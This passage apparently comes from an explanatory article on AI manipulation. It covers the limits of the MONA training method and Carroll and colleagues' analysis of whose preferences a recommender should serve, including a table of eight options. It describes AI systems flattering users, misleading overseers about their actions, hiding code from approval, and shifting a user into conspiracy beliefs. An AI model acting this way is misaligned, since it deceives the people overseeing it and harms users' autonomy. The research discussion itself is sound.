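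Whether the method works depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. When the researchers based approval on the actual decisions of a separate, fixed model, the hidden code came back, because favorable descriptions influenced that model too. The overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out. This rules out strategies that work well for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

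MONA doesn't help against manipulation that is rewarded within a single step. A chatbot that gets an immediate thumbs-up for flattering a user would still learn to flatter. The therapy and political conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments are of this kind. A system trained with MONA can also learn to mislead its overseer about the current action. In January 2025, MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify the loss of performance. They advised more monitoring first.

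### Whose preferences should count?

All of these remedies assume that the designer can tell unwanted influence from help. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2024 that telling them apart is itself a problem, because influence may be good by the preferences a person had before it but bad by the ones they have afterward, or the reverse.

Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original preferences value each conspiracy video at −100, and his changed preferences value it at 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, it loses 100 on the first video and gains 100 on every later one. Its total is therefore positive from the third video on, even though Bob would originally have been horrified by the result.

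The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose evaluation the system should maximise:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| The one they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve further |
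| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves nothing to do |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait |
| One that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All those the person could come to have | Often leaves nothing to do |

If a system serves Bob's initial preferences and he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns them, it will work to keep him one. Serving people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. A system that maximises his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even after he becomes unhappy and wants to stop.

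One reply is to remove the incentive to change people and let their preferences develop on their own. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, so people could still change their minds after hearing a good argument. Path-specific objectives follow the same approach. Their designers don't have to rank one set of preferences above another, but they do have to decide what counts as development without the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that a system relying on a fixed record of someone's tastes will serve that person badly when they take up a new interest for their own reasons. Carroll and colleagues add that a tutor or a therapy chatbot exists to influence people, so removing all influence would defeat its purpose.

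The rule in the last row of the table allows influence only when every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. This rule avoids choosing between sets of preferences, but Bob's two sets disagree completely, so the system may do nothing at all.

Carroll and colleagues give a more practical reply: people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles whose preferences count, so AI systems might do the same without an objective that is correct in every case. A designer would still have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, because the mathematics doesn't determine that. For example, if the videos were about classical music instead of conspiracies, many people would want the system to show them, even if every number stayed the same.
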